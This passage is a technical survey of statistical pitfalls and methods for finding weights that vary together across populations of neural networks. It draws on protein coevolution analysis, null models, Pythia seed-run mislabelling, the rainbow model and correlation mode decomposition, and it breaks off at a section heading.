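Matching each unit in one network to its most similar unit in another inflates the similarity of the matched pairs, because each match is the best of many candidates. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 100 dimensions, two random vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the best of 1,000 random candidates will have a similarity of about 0.3. The best would be about 0.8 in 10 dimensions and about 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions. If someone matched each of 1,000 units to its closest partner in another network using 100-dimensional vectors, an average similarity of 0.3 would not by itself be evidence of any correspondence.

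When the vectors contain weights, we can choose each match using half of the entries and score it on the other half. The scores of random pairs will then return to about zero.

When units are matched by their activations, testing the matches on new inputs does not fully rule out matches that arise by chance. If the units of both networks are random directions in the same 100-dimensional space, the best pair will have a correlation of about 0.3 on new inputs too. A better control is to replace one network's units with random directions in its activation space and repeat the whole matching procedure. The real units should match clearly better than the random directions.

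### Ancestry

Now suppose that 25 of the 50 models are fine-tuned from base A and the other 25 from base B. Two weights are each 0.05 larger in B than in A, and fine-tuning changes each independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the bases contributes 0.025² = 0.000625 to each weight's variance across the 50 models, and fine-tuning contributes 0.0001. The expected correlation between the two weights is 0.000625 / 0.000725 ≈ 0.86.

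When 50 models are fine-tuned from two bases, any two weights that differ enough between the bases will be correlated across the models, whatever the weights do. The 50 models provide only two observations of these differences, one for each base. Subtracting the base's weights from each fine-tuned model leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, which removes the correlation.

Biologists have dealt with this problem for much longer, because proteins also descend from common ancestors. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acids. Researchers line up related proteins from many species in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. They look for positions that vary together, much as one might look for weights that vary together across models.

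*Protein sectors*, by Teşileanu, Colwell and Leibler (2014), explains the method known as statistical coupling analysis. It multiplies each entry of the covariance matrix by two factors that depend on conservation, meaning how little a position varies across the family:

C̃ᵢⱼ = φᵢφⱼCᵢⱼ, with φᵢ roughly equal to log[fᵢ / (1 − fᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is the frequency of the most common amino acid at position i. The method then takes the leading eigenvectors of this matrix and defines a sector as a set of positions with large entries, by analogy with the sectors that appear in correlations between stock prices. Some experiments found that changing the amino acids in different sectors affected different properties of the protein, which suggested that each sector might control one property.

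Ancestry can also produce such groups. The study that introduced this version of the method discarded its leading component for this reason, but one sector it found in a family of digestive and related enzymes still separated vertebrates from invertebrates. Dietler, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of phylogeny on the inference of functional sectors from protein*, take this as a sign that ancestry contributed to the sector.

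Dietler and colleagues measured the effect in simulated sequences of 200 positions, each with the value +1 or −1. A sequence's function depends on the trait τ = ΣDᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ is the value at position i and Dᵢ is that position's effect. Twenty positions have effects of around 5 and form the true sector, while the other 180 have effects of around 0.5. Selection favours sequences whose trait is close to a target value.

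They generated some sequences independently and others from a common ancestor. The ancestor split in two, and each descendant split again, for 11 generations in total, producing 2,048 related sequences. Each branch had a fixed number of mutations. As a control, they generated sequences on the same kind of tree without selection, so any correlation in them had to come from ancestry or chance.

For independent sequences, statistical coupling analysis produced large eigenvalues that were clearly due to selection. When the sequences were closely related, with only five mutations per branch, these large eigenvalues no longer stood out, and the eigenvalues were nearly the same with and without selection. Ancestry strongly affected the largest eigenvalues of the ordinary covariance matrix, while selection hardly affected them.

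This is a serious warning for tables of fine-tuned models and checkpoints, where the largest components are usually the first thing one looks at.

### Conservation

Statistical coupling analysis creates a different difficulty because its weighting favors conserved positions. Suppose that the most common amino acid has a frequency of 0.9 at each of two positions and 0.6 at each of two others. If both pairs are equally correlated, the first pair's entry in the weighted matrix will be about 11 times as large as the second's. The leading eigenvector may therefore mostly pick out conserved positions, which one could find by examining each column separately.

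Teşileanu and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment on PDZ, a protein domain that binds to other proteins. The experimenters had replaced each amino acid in the domain with each of the 19 alternatives and measured how well the resulting proteins bound. Changes at about a quarter of the positions significantly affected binding. Of the 21 positions in the sector, 14 were functionally important by this measure, far more than expected by chance. But 14 of the 21 most conserved positions were also important, although the two sets shared only 57% of their positions.

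The original experimenters published a chart in which the sector looked better than conservation. According to Teşileanu and colleagues, the chart mistakenly omitted the five sector positions where changes had no significant effect.

Correlations can still contain information that conservation misses. Teşileanu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which many artificial protein sequences worked if they preserved the correlations between positions, while sequences that preserved only the amino acid frequencies at each position did not. Their objection concerns proteins with a single sector, where correlations had not been shown to improve predictions of which positions are functional. Anyone who finds a group of important weights should likewise check whether a simple property of each weight, such as its size or variance, would have identified them just as well.

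Systems whose function is fully known are helpful here. In *Direct Coupling Analysis of Epistasis in Allosteric Materials*, Bravi, Ravasio and colleagues (2018) simulated elastic networks with 408 places where a spring could be present or absent. They evolved the networks so that binding at one site would make binding at a distant site easier. They collected 135,000 networks, each from a different starting point, which ruled out correlations from common ancestry.

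They then used direct coupling analysis, which fits the highest-entropy distribution that matches the observed frequency of each spring and each pair of springs. The fitted distribution predicted very well how much damage adding or removing a single spring would do. Conservation alone predicted this poorly, so conservation's success with the PDZ domain does not carry over to every system.

The method was worse at predicting epistasis, the interaction between two changes. Biologists measure it as the fitness lost by making both changes minus the sum of the losses from making each alone. If a network has a fitness of 0.2 and either change would destroy its function, each change alone lowers fitness by 0.2 and so do both together, so the epistasis is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.2. Direct coupling analysis predicted epistasis between nearby springs but missed strong epistasis between distant ones. New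 networks drawn from the fitted distribution also worked poorly on average, though a few were as good as the evolved ones.

Pairwise coupling can reflect a real function and still give a misleading picture of how the parts work together. Bravi and colleagues argue that this will happen whenever a function requires separate parts to work in concert. They studied spring networks and had over 300 of them for every possible spring, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure.

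### Mechanisms that do not vary

Analyzing covariation can also miss a shared mechanism. Suppose a task requires two weights, w₁ and w₂, to add up to 1 but leaves them otherwise free. Across models, w₁ might vary a great deal, with w₂ always close to 1 − w₁, so the two weights have a correlation near −1. The task depends only on their sum, which barely varies, so the largest principal component is their difference, which has no effect on the task.

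Now suppose the task also fixes w₁. Both columns become constant, so the correlation is undefined (0/0) and the mutual information is zero. The two weights can never appear in a coupled group, even if they are essential and work the same way in every model. In general, covariation can detect less of a mechanism when training constrains it more tightly.

The simulated proteins are the intermediate case. All the selected sequences have nearly the same trait value, so their variation in the direction of the effects D is very small. Dietler and colleagues found that the main sign of selection in the covariance matrix was its smallest eigenvalue. They therefore recommend ICOD, a method that inverts the covariance matrix and sets the diagonal to zero. Inversion turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest, which makes the constrained direction easy to find. The leading eigenvalue of the ICOD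 matrix still stood out when the sequences were closely related, though less clearly. In 30 natural protein families where the effects of mutations had been measured, ICOD and conservation were the best at identifying important positions.

ICOD would be hard to use on most populations of models. With 50 models and 1,000 weights, at least 951 directions have zero variance in the sample because there are too few models. We cannot tell which of these directions training holds fixed, and we cannot invert the covariance matrix without adding assumptions. By contrast, Dietler and colleagues had about ten sequences for every position.

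Conservation is easier to measure because it needs only one column at a time. For proteins, Teşileanu and colleagues compare the frequency fᵢ(a) of each amino acid a at position i with its background frequency q(a) across proteins in general:

Dᵢ = Σ fᵢ(a) log[fᵢ(a) / q(a)]

If every sequence has the same amino acid at a position and that amino acid's background frequency is 5%, Dᵢ is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. For weights, the natural background is their distribution before training. After matching and rescaling the units, we could look for weights that vary much less across trained networks than across untrained ones. But in fine-tuned models, a weight may be the same across models just because fine-tuning never changed it.

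Correlations miss a perfectly conserved mechanism only when each row of the data is a model. If each row is an input, a neuron's activation varies across rows even if its weights are the same in every network, so the activations of two copies of a perfectly conserved neuron will have a correlation of 1. Interventions can also detect a conserved mechanism, since we can remove the same part from each network and compare the effects.

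### Null models

A null model is artificial or scrambled data that lacks the structure being sought. We run the entire analysis on many such datasets and count how often the result is at least as strong as the real one. If this happens b times in B attempts, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1). The result depends on which features of the real data the null model keeps:

| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
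|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each column across all models | Each weight's own distribution | All dependence, including dependence from ancestry |
| Shuffle each column within families of related models | Differences between families | Dependence within families |
| Rotate each set of activations at random and repeat the analysis | The overall spread of the activations | Agreement between their directions |
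| Use untrained networks | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the networks learned |
| Train on scrambled targets | The general effects of training | The relation between inputs and correct outputs |

If the models come from two base models, shuffling columns across the whole table will make correlations due to ancestry look highly significant. Shuffling only among models that share a base preserves those correlations in the null data, so they no longer look significant.

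Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much the choice matters in *DECODESHARE*. Their rows are the internal states of one language model at one layer, recorded while it answers questions from several tasks. They want to know whether the model uses the same directions in its activation space for all of the tasks, so the coupling they measure is between tasks within a single model.

The DecodeShare method pools the states from all tasks, runs principal component analysis, and keeps enough components to account for 95% of the variance. A component counts as shared if it accounts for at least 0.1% of the retained variance in every task, or in a chosen number of them. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model from Meta, 109 of 2,989 components were shared across eight tasks.

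They compared this count with two null models. One permutes the data within each task, which keeps the task's own values but breaks their correspondence with other tasks. The other scrambles the data with random orthogonal transformations and re-estimates the components. In 2,000 permutations and 200 scrambles, neither null model produced as many shared components as the real data.

The two null models gave conflicting results when Shao and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.03% and required a component to pass in at least eight of 13 tasks. In a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, 670 of 2,812 components counted as shared. The permutation test still gave its lowest possible p-value, 0.0005, but the scramble test gave 1.0, meaning that every scrambled dataset had at least as many shared components as the real one. The same thing happened with Falcon-7B.

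The threshold explains much of this. If a task's variance were spread evenly over 2,812 components, each would account for 0.036% of it, so a component could pass the 0.03% threshold with less than an average share. Re-estimating the components also matters, because principal component analysis finds directions with a large total variance, and these often have some variance in many tasks at once. A null model that only shuffles the results after this step loses a pattern that the method creates. The scramble test repeats the step, so it affects the null data as much as the real data.

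Passing both tests does not guarantee a stable answer. When Shao and colleagues used 13 tasks with the original threshold, no component of Llama-2-7B-Chat was shared by all 13, though 35 were shared by at least eight. At the lower threshold, the model passed both tests, but 57% of its components counted as shared, which is too many to be a small common core.

Statistical significance also doesn't show whether the model uses the shared directions. Shao and colleagues removed 48 of them while the model was generating its answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.5 percentage points over seven tasks, whereas removing 48 random directions had almost no effect. However, the shared directions carry much more of the total activity than random ones, so removing them disturbs the model more.

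They therefore compared disturbances of equal average size. On one set of commonsense questions, removing the shared directions cut accuracy from 51.7% to 21.7%. Accuracy was 47.8% when they matched the disturbance by altering the same number of other directions more strongly, and 54.0% when they matched it by removing 1,843 other directions. This is fairly strong evidence that which directions are removed matters, at least for this task. The difference was smaller when the interventions were 1.5 times as strong, with accuracy at 21.0% for the shared directions and 24.0% for the same number of others. Removing the shared directions made almost no difference on another task, StrategyQA.

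Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis in several models but estimated the directions separately for each and did not match them between models. Their results therefore support a shared resource within each model but do not establish whether different models have the same one.

Untrained networks also show how much correlation the inputs alone can produce. Suppose images have 100 pixels, and every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.5 because some images are brighter than others. Two units from separate untrained networks with independent random weights will both respond to brightness, so their responses before the nonlinear function will have an average absolute correlation of about 0.28. Choosing the best match among many units would raise the correlation further. Correlations between trained networks' activations should be judged against this baseline rather than zero. The baseline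 can be surprisingly high for vision models.

Training a network on scrambled targets, as Rajpal and Goodman did, is a stricter control than using an untrained network, because an untrained network differs from a trained one in ways unrelated to the task.

### Wrong labels

All of these controls require knowing how the models are related, and the labels on public models can be wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found this while studying subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's output picks up an unrelated preference. They fine-tuned teachers to favour a particular animal, then trained students on number sequences the teachers had written. They were testing whether the preference would pass between models with different initial weights or a different order of training data.

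PolyPythias seemed ideal for this. Besides runs that vary both the initial weights and the data order, it includes versions of the 160-million-parameter model that are supposed to vary only one: the initial weights in the "weight-seed" runs and the data order in the "data-seed" runs.

Tang and colleagues compared the earliest checkpoints of these runs with those of the original Pythia-160M. The weight-seed runs had different random weights at step 0, but at step 1 their weights were identical to the original model's, which suggests that something had reset them. To confirm that training continued from the reset weights, they checked rows of the embedding table that correspond to no token. Such rows receive no signal from the data and only shrink through weight decay. In the final models, these rows still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine similarity above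 0.999999997.

The weight-seed runs therefore shared their initial weights and data order with the original model, but still ended up about as far from it as the data-seed runs did. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights using running averages of past gradients (the directions in which changing the weights would reduce the error). The first gradient came from the discarded weights and apparently stayed in those averages after the reset. Tang and colleagues could calculate the effect exactly for one set of parameters, where this explanation predicted the next update almost perfectly.

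They checked the data order by finding which tokens' embedding rows had changed by each early checkpoint, since this reveals which tokens the model had seen. The data-seed runs were supposed to have the same data orders as the same-numbered runs in which both factors vary, but they did not. Pairs that appeared to differ only in initial weights therefore also differed in data order.

Treating the weight-seed runs as independent would be the ancestry mistake, because their units would already correspond by number and any similarity between the runs could come from their common starting point. This problem does not affect the runs in which both factors vary, because their initial weights differ.

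Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with new initial weights, then looked for students that favoured the animal more than every control student did. Some students will do this by chance in a large number of runs, so the team used 20,000 permutations to estimate how many to expect. When the teacher and student differed in both initial weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, compared with a 95th percentile of 586 under the null model. Among these students, the median rise in the animal's probability was only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 when teacher and student shared only their data order, 6.0 when they shared only their initial weights, and 35.3 when they came from the same model.

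Models can be trained differently even when their labels are correct. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original seeds and the original version of the training software, but on eight processors instead of 32. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as well as between models with different data orders. Another copy, trained with a newer version of the software, followed a different learning-rate schedule, so its updates were about 6% larger in total. They noticed this because the unused embedding rows had shrunk more. In a table that mixed models from both versions, the sizes of all the weights in those rows would rise and fall together, even though those weights do nothing.

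## Weights in networks trained independently

When each network starts from its own random weights, chance, the architecture, the training data and the task can still make weights vary together across networks, but a common starting point cannot. Units are numbered arbitrarily in each network, so most work on such networks describes the distribution of weights in a whole layer rather than tracking individual weights.

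### The rainbow model

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which each layer's weights are random draws from a distribution that all the networks share. Each neuron is one observation, with its incoming weights as the columns, so a layer of 500 neurons provides 500 rows from a single network.

In the first layer, each neuron's incoming weights wᵢ are an independent draw from the shared distribution. Two networks will have different neurons, and no reordering will make them match. But we can still compare how similar two inputs x and x′ look to each network:

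k(x, x′) = (1/d) Σ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′)

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer. The sum is an average over independent draws, so in a wide layer it is nearly the same whichever neurons are drawn. If every pair of inputs has the same similarity in two networks, the networks' activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

The next layer receives these rotated activations, so its weights have to rotate too if it is to compute the same thing. The rainbow model assumes that layers depend on each other only in this way:

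Wⱼ = W′ⱼ Aⱼ₋₁

The rows of W′ⱼ are independent draws from the shared distribution for layer j. Aⱼ₋₁ is the rotation that aligns this network's previous layer with a common reference. In the Gaussian version, the draws have mean zero and a shared covariance matrix Cⱼ, which gives

Ĉⱼ = Aⱼ₋₁ᵀ Cⱼ Aⱼ₋₁ and Wⱼ = Gⱼ Ĉⱼ^½

Ĉⱼ is the covariance in this particular network, and the entries of Gⱼ are independent standard normal numbers.

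As an example, suppose each neuron has two inputs and the shared covariance matrix has a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along the other. The previous layers of networks A and B are rotated by 45° in opposite directions:

| | Variances of the two weights | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Network B | 2.5 and 2.5 | −0.6 |
| A and B pooled without alignment | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 |
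| Either network after alignment | 4 and 1 | 0 |

Pooling the raw weights hides that each network relies on one direction more than the other. Guth and colleagues therefore align the networks before averaging their covariances.

Guth and colleagues prove that networks built this way approach a single function as their layers get wider. For one layer, the expected squared error in k shrinks at least as fast as 1/d. The activations also converge after rotation, at a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs. If the neurons can only be reordered, convergence becomes much slower as the number of inputs grows. The proof covers networks drawn from the model, and they leave open whether gradient training produces such networks in general.

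### How well trained networks fit the model

Guth and colleagues compared activations in two kinds of image classifier, ResNets and scattering networks. ResNets learn all their filters, while scattering networks use fixed wavelets (small wave-like patterns) as spatial filters and learn only how to combine the channels. The widths varied by a factor of 64. To avoid overfitting, the team computed the rotations on training images and measured the remaining error on test images.

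In scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, the error fell in every layer as width increased. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it fell in most layers, but in the last few layers of the widest version it was still about as large as the activations.

The comparison of weight covariances was much more restricted. It used only scattering networks with three hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, because the computation needed for alignment grows with the cube of the width. These networks reached 84% accuracy at large width. The team estimated the covariances from ten networks at each width and compared them with an estimate from ten very wide networks. The difference shrank as a power law in the width. Accuracy depended on only about 30 directions in a layer 128 units wide, and the other directions looked like noise left over from initialisation.

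A further check used 50 scattering networks with seven hidden layers. If the networks share a covariance, dividing it out of each network's aligned weights should leave something close to pure noise. In the sixth layer, over 25% of the eigenvalues of the raw weights' covariance fell outside the range expected for noise. After the team divided out the shared covariance, 8% did, compared with 2% in the second layer and 4% in the fourth. Guth and colleagues state that trained weights are still statistically distinguishable from Gaussian ones.

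Their most interesting test replaces every neuron in a trained network:

1. Estimate each layer's covariance from one trained network.
2. Draw new first-layer weights with the first layer's covariance.
3. Run the training images through the new layer and find the rotation that aligns its activations with the original's.
4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly, draw that layer's weights, and continue to the last hidden layer.
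5. Rotate the original network's final classifier to fit the new activations.

At the greatest width, the resampled network classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92% for the trained one. Retraining only the final classifier raised the resampled network's accuracy to 89%.

The 85% accuracy is better evidence than a simple match in accuracy because it comes from the original classifier, which can only work if the new activations line up with the old ones after a rotation. But some of the accuracy may come from the architecture. Guth and colleagues note that most comparable methods without learned covariances stay below 83%, although one untrained method reached 90%.

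The shared covariance may also reflect the images more than the task. In 50 networks, the team found the main directions of each layer's incoming activations without using labels. These directions captured almost as much of the weights' variance as the weights' own principal components did, especially in early layers. Networks trained to sort the same images into different classes might therefore share much of their covariance.

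Individual weights, by contrast, depend mostly on the random seed. In the seven-layer network, training stretched the weights along certain fixed directions, while each neuron largely kept its position relative to the others. Undoing the stretch nearly recovers the initial weights. The networks share this stretch rather than individual neurons, so looking for the same neuron in two networks makes little sense in this setting.

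The Gaussian version works less well in narrow networks, and on ImageNet it was inadequate even for scattering networks at the widths people use in practice. It also depends on the fixed wavelets, because a single Gaussian distribution cannot produce learned spatial filters, which respond to particular orientations and frequencies. The argument against matching individual neurons does not apply to some neurons in ImageNet networks, because they specialise in recognisable content.

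### A thousand retrained networks

Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, treat each network as one observation. They trained a small classifier on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits 1,000 times with Gaussian initial weights and 1,000 times with uniform ones. The classifier has three hidden layers of ten neurons each and ten outputs, which gives three 10 × 10 weight matrices to study.

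A general Gaussian distribution over 100 weights has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. Since the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary, Hirst and Ramgoolam require the distribution to stay the same when the rows and columns of the matrix undergo the same reordering. This leaves only 13 parameters, two for the means and 11 for the variances and covariances. It also makes alignment unnecessary, because they fit the parameters to 13 sums that do not change under reordering. Four of these sums are shown here, averaged over the 1,000 networks with Gaussian initial weights:

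| Sum over the matrix | Expected before training | After training, matrices 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ΣWᵢⱼ (all weights) | 0 | 3.8, 5.1, −6.3 |
| ΣWᵢⱼ² (squared weights) | 10 | 14, 19, 27 |
| ΣWᵢⱼWᵢₖ (products within a row) | 10 | 13, 18, 20 |
| ΣWᵢⱼWₖₗ (all products) | 10 | 23, 39, 71 |

Training moved the 13 averages by a mean of 64 standard errors from their initial values, or 234 with uniform initial weights. The sum of squares moved furthest, so the clearest change is that the weights grew. The shift was larger in later matrices. With Gaussian initial weights, it was 25 standard errors in the first matrix and 110 in the last. Weight decay made the shifts similar in all three matrices.

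Hirst and Ramgoolam tested the fitted model by using it to predict 39 further sums that involve products of three or four weights. In a Gaussian distribution, the means and covariances determine the averages of all such products. For example, if a single weight has mean zero and variance s², the average of w⁴ must be 3s⁴. The uniform initial weights do not fit this pattern. Their variance is 1/30, so a Gaussian model predicts that ΣWᵢⱼ⁴ averages 0.33, but the true value is 0.20. Training quickly removed most of this mismatch, and by the end the model's errors on all 39 sums were well below one standard deviation.

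That is a lenient standard, because the standard deviation measures how much individual networks differ. The standard error of an average over 1,000 networks is about 32 times smaller than that, so an error of half a standard deviation would be about 16 standard errors. The 13 parameters summarize these small networks well, but the result does not establish that the networks' weights are Gaussian.

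The Gaussian fit got worse as Hirst and Ramgoolam widened the layers from 10 to 640 neurons, mainly for the sums of cubes and fourth powers. This seems to contradict Guth and colleagues, who found that the Gaussian approximation improved with width. The measure of error may partly explain the difference. A sum over more weights varies relatively less between networks, so the same departure from a Gaussian equals more standard deviations. If the weights were nearly independent, it would equal 64 times as many at width 640 as at width 10.

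The two results can both be right. In the rainbow model, the weights are Gaussian only given the previous layer. Pooling unaligned networks mixes Gaussians with different variances, which produces more extreme values than a single Gaussian would. The architectures and datasets also differ.

### Recovering changes in the training data

Within each population described so far, every network had the same training data. Guan instead trained networks on data from successive periods and asked whether the timing of changes in the data could be detected from their weights. The study includes the 350 classifiers of Reddit posts, which cover 2013 to 2018 in 60-day windows, and 560 classifiers that predict star ratings from Yelp reviews, which cover 2008 to 2022 in 90-day windows.

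Before alignment, the networks clustered by seed, which suggests that Guan used the same ten seeds in every window. If so, the 350 rows come from only ten independent sets of initial weights, though reusing them helps to isolate the effect of the data. After alignment, the networks clustered by window and traced a path through time. Guan kept three principal components, which accounted for about 11% of the variance in the weights on each dataset.

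Guan then averaged the ten networks in each window and fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence of averages. This model assigns each window to one of several hidden states, each with its own typical weights. Guan constrained the model so that the sequence could only stay in its current state or move to the next one. This divided the Reddit data into 11 periods and the Yelp data into 15.

The final Reddit model is very flexible for the amount of data. It has 76 parameters (three means and three variances for each of 11 states, plus the transition probabilities), fitted to 35 × 3 = 105 numbers. Guan checked the number of states on held-out seeds, but those networks came from the same windows, so the check could not show whether the periods would also appear in other data.

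As a test of whether the periods matter, Guan applied every network to every other window. Performance was measured by macro F1, which averages a score between 0 and 1 over the classes, and adjusted for how difficult each test window was:

| Advantage of testing within the same period | Reddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Periods found from the weights | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Same number of equal-sized periods | 0.104 | 0.017 |
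| Periods found from the weights, comparing windows equally far apart in time | 0.027 | 0.006 |

All the differences were statistically significant, but cutting the timeline into equal pieces did nearly as well. The mix of classes also explains much of how well networks transferred between periods. On Reddit, the difference in class mix between two periods had a rank correlation of −0.88 with transfer, compared with −0.62 for the distance between the networks' weights. A within-period advantage remained after Guan controlled for class mix and time, though on Yelp it was very small and one of the two tests gave a slightly negative raw coefficient.

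The weights evidently record changes in the data. For detecting shared mechanisms, the study is a useful example of how an outside cause can make weights vary together. If one class becomes more common, training may raise the output bias for that class and adjust many other weights, which will then all vary together across the 350 rows. This coupling is real, but it could disappear completely in networks trained on a single window.

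### Information in individual connections

There is one kind of network for which we can derive the dependence between connections and data almost entirely by hand. Fan and Mysore (2024), in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, study Hebbian networks, which store patterns without any gradient training. A pattern k gives each neuron i an activity level xᵢᵏ, and the connection between neurons i and j is the sum, over all N patterns, of the product of their activities:

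wᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢᵏ xⱼᵏ

There is no seed here. One observation is a network built from a fresh random set of patterns.

Fan and Mysore ask how much a connection w reveals about one stored pattern. Once we know that pattern, its term in the sum is a constant, and only the sum over the other patterns, w*, remains uncertain. Adding a constant does not change entropy, so

I(w; pattern) = H(w) − H(w*)

They assume that the logarithms of the activities are Gaussian. Each product then has a Gaussian logarithm too, and so, approximately, does the sum. If ln w has mean μ and standard deviation s, its entropy is μ + ln s plus a constant, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The information is therefore

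I(w; pattern) = (μ − μ*) + (ln s − ln s*)

where the starred values belong to w*. For several connections together, they add up the differences in μ and replace ln s with ½ ln |S|, where S is the covariance matrix of the logarithms. This requires the further approximation that the logarithms are jointly Gaussian.

If the network stores ten patterns, and the logarithms of the activities are independent with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the formulas imply that one connection carries about 0.094 bits about any one pattern. With 100 patterns, this falls to about 0.007 bits, because each pattern makes up a much smaller part of the sum.

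The weights of the connections between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 1 and 3 both depend on neuron 1's activity, so their logarithms have a correlation of about 0.40, while connections with no neuron in common are uncorrelated. Two weights can therefore depend on each other quite strongly just because they share a neuron.

Fan and Mysore report that the connections carry synergistic information about the data. In the ten-pattern example, the two connections carry 0.189 bits together, while their separate amounts sum to 0.187 bits. This excess of under 1% may be smaller than the approximation error, although it could add up over many connections.

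The derivation depends on a simple formula that gives every weight directly from the data, and networks trained by gradient descent have no such formula. The synergy also concerns what can be learned about a stored pattern from the weights, not whether separately trained networks have weights with a common structure.

### Weight by weight

No study appears to have estimated mutual information or total correlation between individual weights across many independently trained networks, treating each network as one sample. Fan and Mysore observe that researchers have mostly applied information theory to the activity of neurons and much less to their connections.

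Hirst and Ramgoolam's averages allow a rough estimate of the correlation between raw, unaligned weights. In their first matrix, the products within a row add up to 13, including squares that add up to 14, so the products of different weights in the same row add up to about −1. These 900 products average −0.0011. Subtracting the squared mean weight, 0.0014, gives a covariance of about −0.0025. Dividing by the variance, about 0.14, gives a correlation of roughly −0.02. The correlation is close to zero for weights with no neuron in common.

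Because the hidden units are unaligned, every pair of weights in a row has the same true correlation. The Gaussian formula gives a total correlation of only about 0.2 bits for all 100 weights. The published values are rounded, so the total could be between 0.1 and 0.4 bits.

Weights can be far from independent even when these numbers are small, as networks A and B from the rainbow example show. Suppose half the population is like A, where a neuron's two incoming weights have a correlation of 0.6, and half is like B, where the correlation is −0.6. Let each network have two such neurons. A neuron's two weights have the same sign about 70% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. Across the whole population, they have the same sign exactly 50% of the time, and any three of a network's four signs are independent.

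Yet if the signs of the first neuron's weights match each other, the network is more likely to be an A, so the signs of the second neuron's weights probably match each other too. The signs match in both neurons or in neither in about 58% of networks, instead of the 50% expected by chance. This dependence appears only when all four signs are considered together, like the XOR case with one more variable, so the calculation above doesn't detect it.

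Aligning the previous layer makes this hidden dependence visible in single columns, with a variance of 4 in one and 1 in the other. A direct study would therefore need to align its networks before measuring anything. The networks in *Model Zoos* could supply enough rows, but their varied training conditions would introduce more dependence.

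## Parameters that change together during training

When each row of the table is a checkpoint from the same training run, every unit keeps the same index across rows, so the units don't need to be aligned. Each column is one weight's path through training, and weights whose paths have the same shape form a coupled group. These groups can describe a training run very compactly. It is much harder to establish whether they also pick out parts of the network that learn something together.

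### Correlation mode decomposition

Turjeman, Berkov and colleagues (2022), in *The Underlying Correlated Dynamics in Neural Training*, introduced a method called correlation mode decomposition. It sorts the weights into groups, called modes, and describes each group by the path of one of its members:

1. Save all the weights after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and subtract each weight's average from its path.
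2. Pick 1,000 weights at random and compute the absolute correlation between every pair of their paths.
3. Cluster these paths hierarchically into M modes.
4. In each mode, choose as the reference the path with the highest total absolute correlation with the others.
5. Assign every remaining weight to the mode whose reference it correlates with most strongly.
6. Write each weight as a scaled and shifted copy of its reference, wᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ·w_ref(t) + bᵢ, with aᵢ and bᵢ fitted by least squares.

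Suppose the reference weight is 1, 2, 4 and 5 at four checkpoints, and another weight is 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1. The second weight always equals 0.9 minus 0.2 times the first. Their correlation is −1, so the two weights belong to the same mode even though they move in opposite directions.

Because only the sampled weights are compared with each other, the running time grows in proportion to the number of weights, not its square. Turjeman and colleagues could therefore apply the method to fairly large networks:

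| Network | Task | Weights | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Telling cats from dogs | 94,000 | 3 |
| PSPNet | Dividing images into labelled regions | 13 million | 10 |
| Vision transformer ViT-b-16 | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 86 million | 2 to 32 |
| StarGAN-v2 generator | Producing images of faces | 43.5 million | 20 |

They tested the reconstruction by putting the fitted weights into the network and measuring its performance. The reconstructed networks usually did about as well as the originals, and sometimes slightly better. For PSPNet, the best reconstruction classified 88.8% of pixels in the validation images correctly, compared with 88.1% for the original.

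Good accuracy cannot show that the grouping is right, because accuracy can also be good without any groups. Turjeman and colleagues varied the number of modes from 1 to 100 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and accuracy barely changed. It was highest with two modes. A single mode, which means no groups, also worked, though less stably.

The fit also has a lot of freedom. The method reduces the 1.3 billion weight values in PSPNet's 100-epoch training history to 26 million coefficients and ten reference paths. The final network has only 13 million weights, so the method has two coefficients for each final weight it reproduces.

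*Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model* (Brokman, Betser and Turjeman, 2023) adapts the method to run during training. The adapted version fixes the reference weights after a warm-up period, then updates the coefficients at each epoch. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 92.4%. Two standard ways of averaging weights over training reached 92.2% and 92.3% without using groups, so most of the gain probably comes from smoothing the weights' paths.

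The method may still be useful for engineering. In federated learning, many computers train copies of a model on their own data and regularly send their weights to a central server. Using two modes, Brokman and colleagues sent only 48% as many weights as usual, with no loss of accuracy. They had to replace weights with their fitted formulas gradually, as the coefficients settled, because training only the reference weights after the warm-up failed.

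In both studies, each mode's weights were spread across the layers. This could reflect a mechanism that spans several layers, or it could reflect the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates throughout the network. Turjeman and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 from ten different initialisations, but they compared only accuracy, not whether the same kinds of weights were grouped together each time. The result therefore does not show whether the networks share a mechanism.

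### Why unrelated paths correlate

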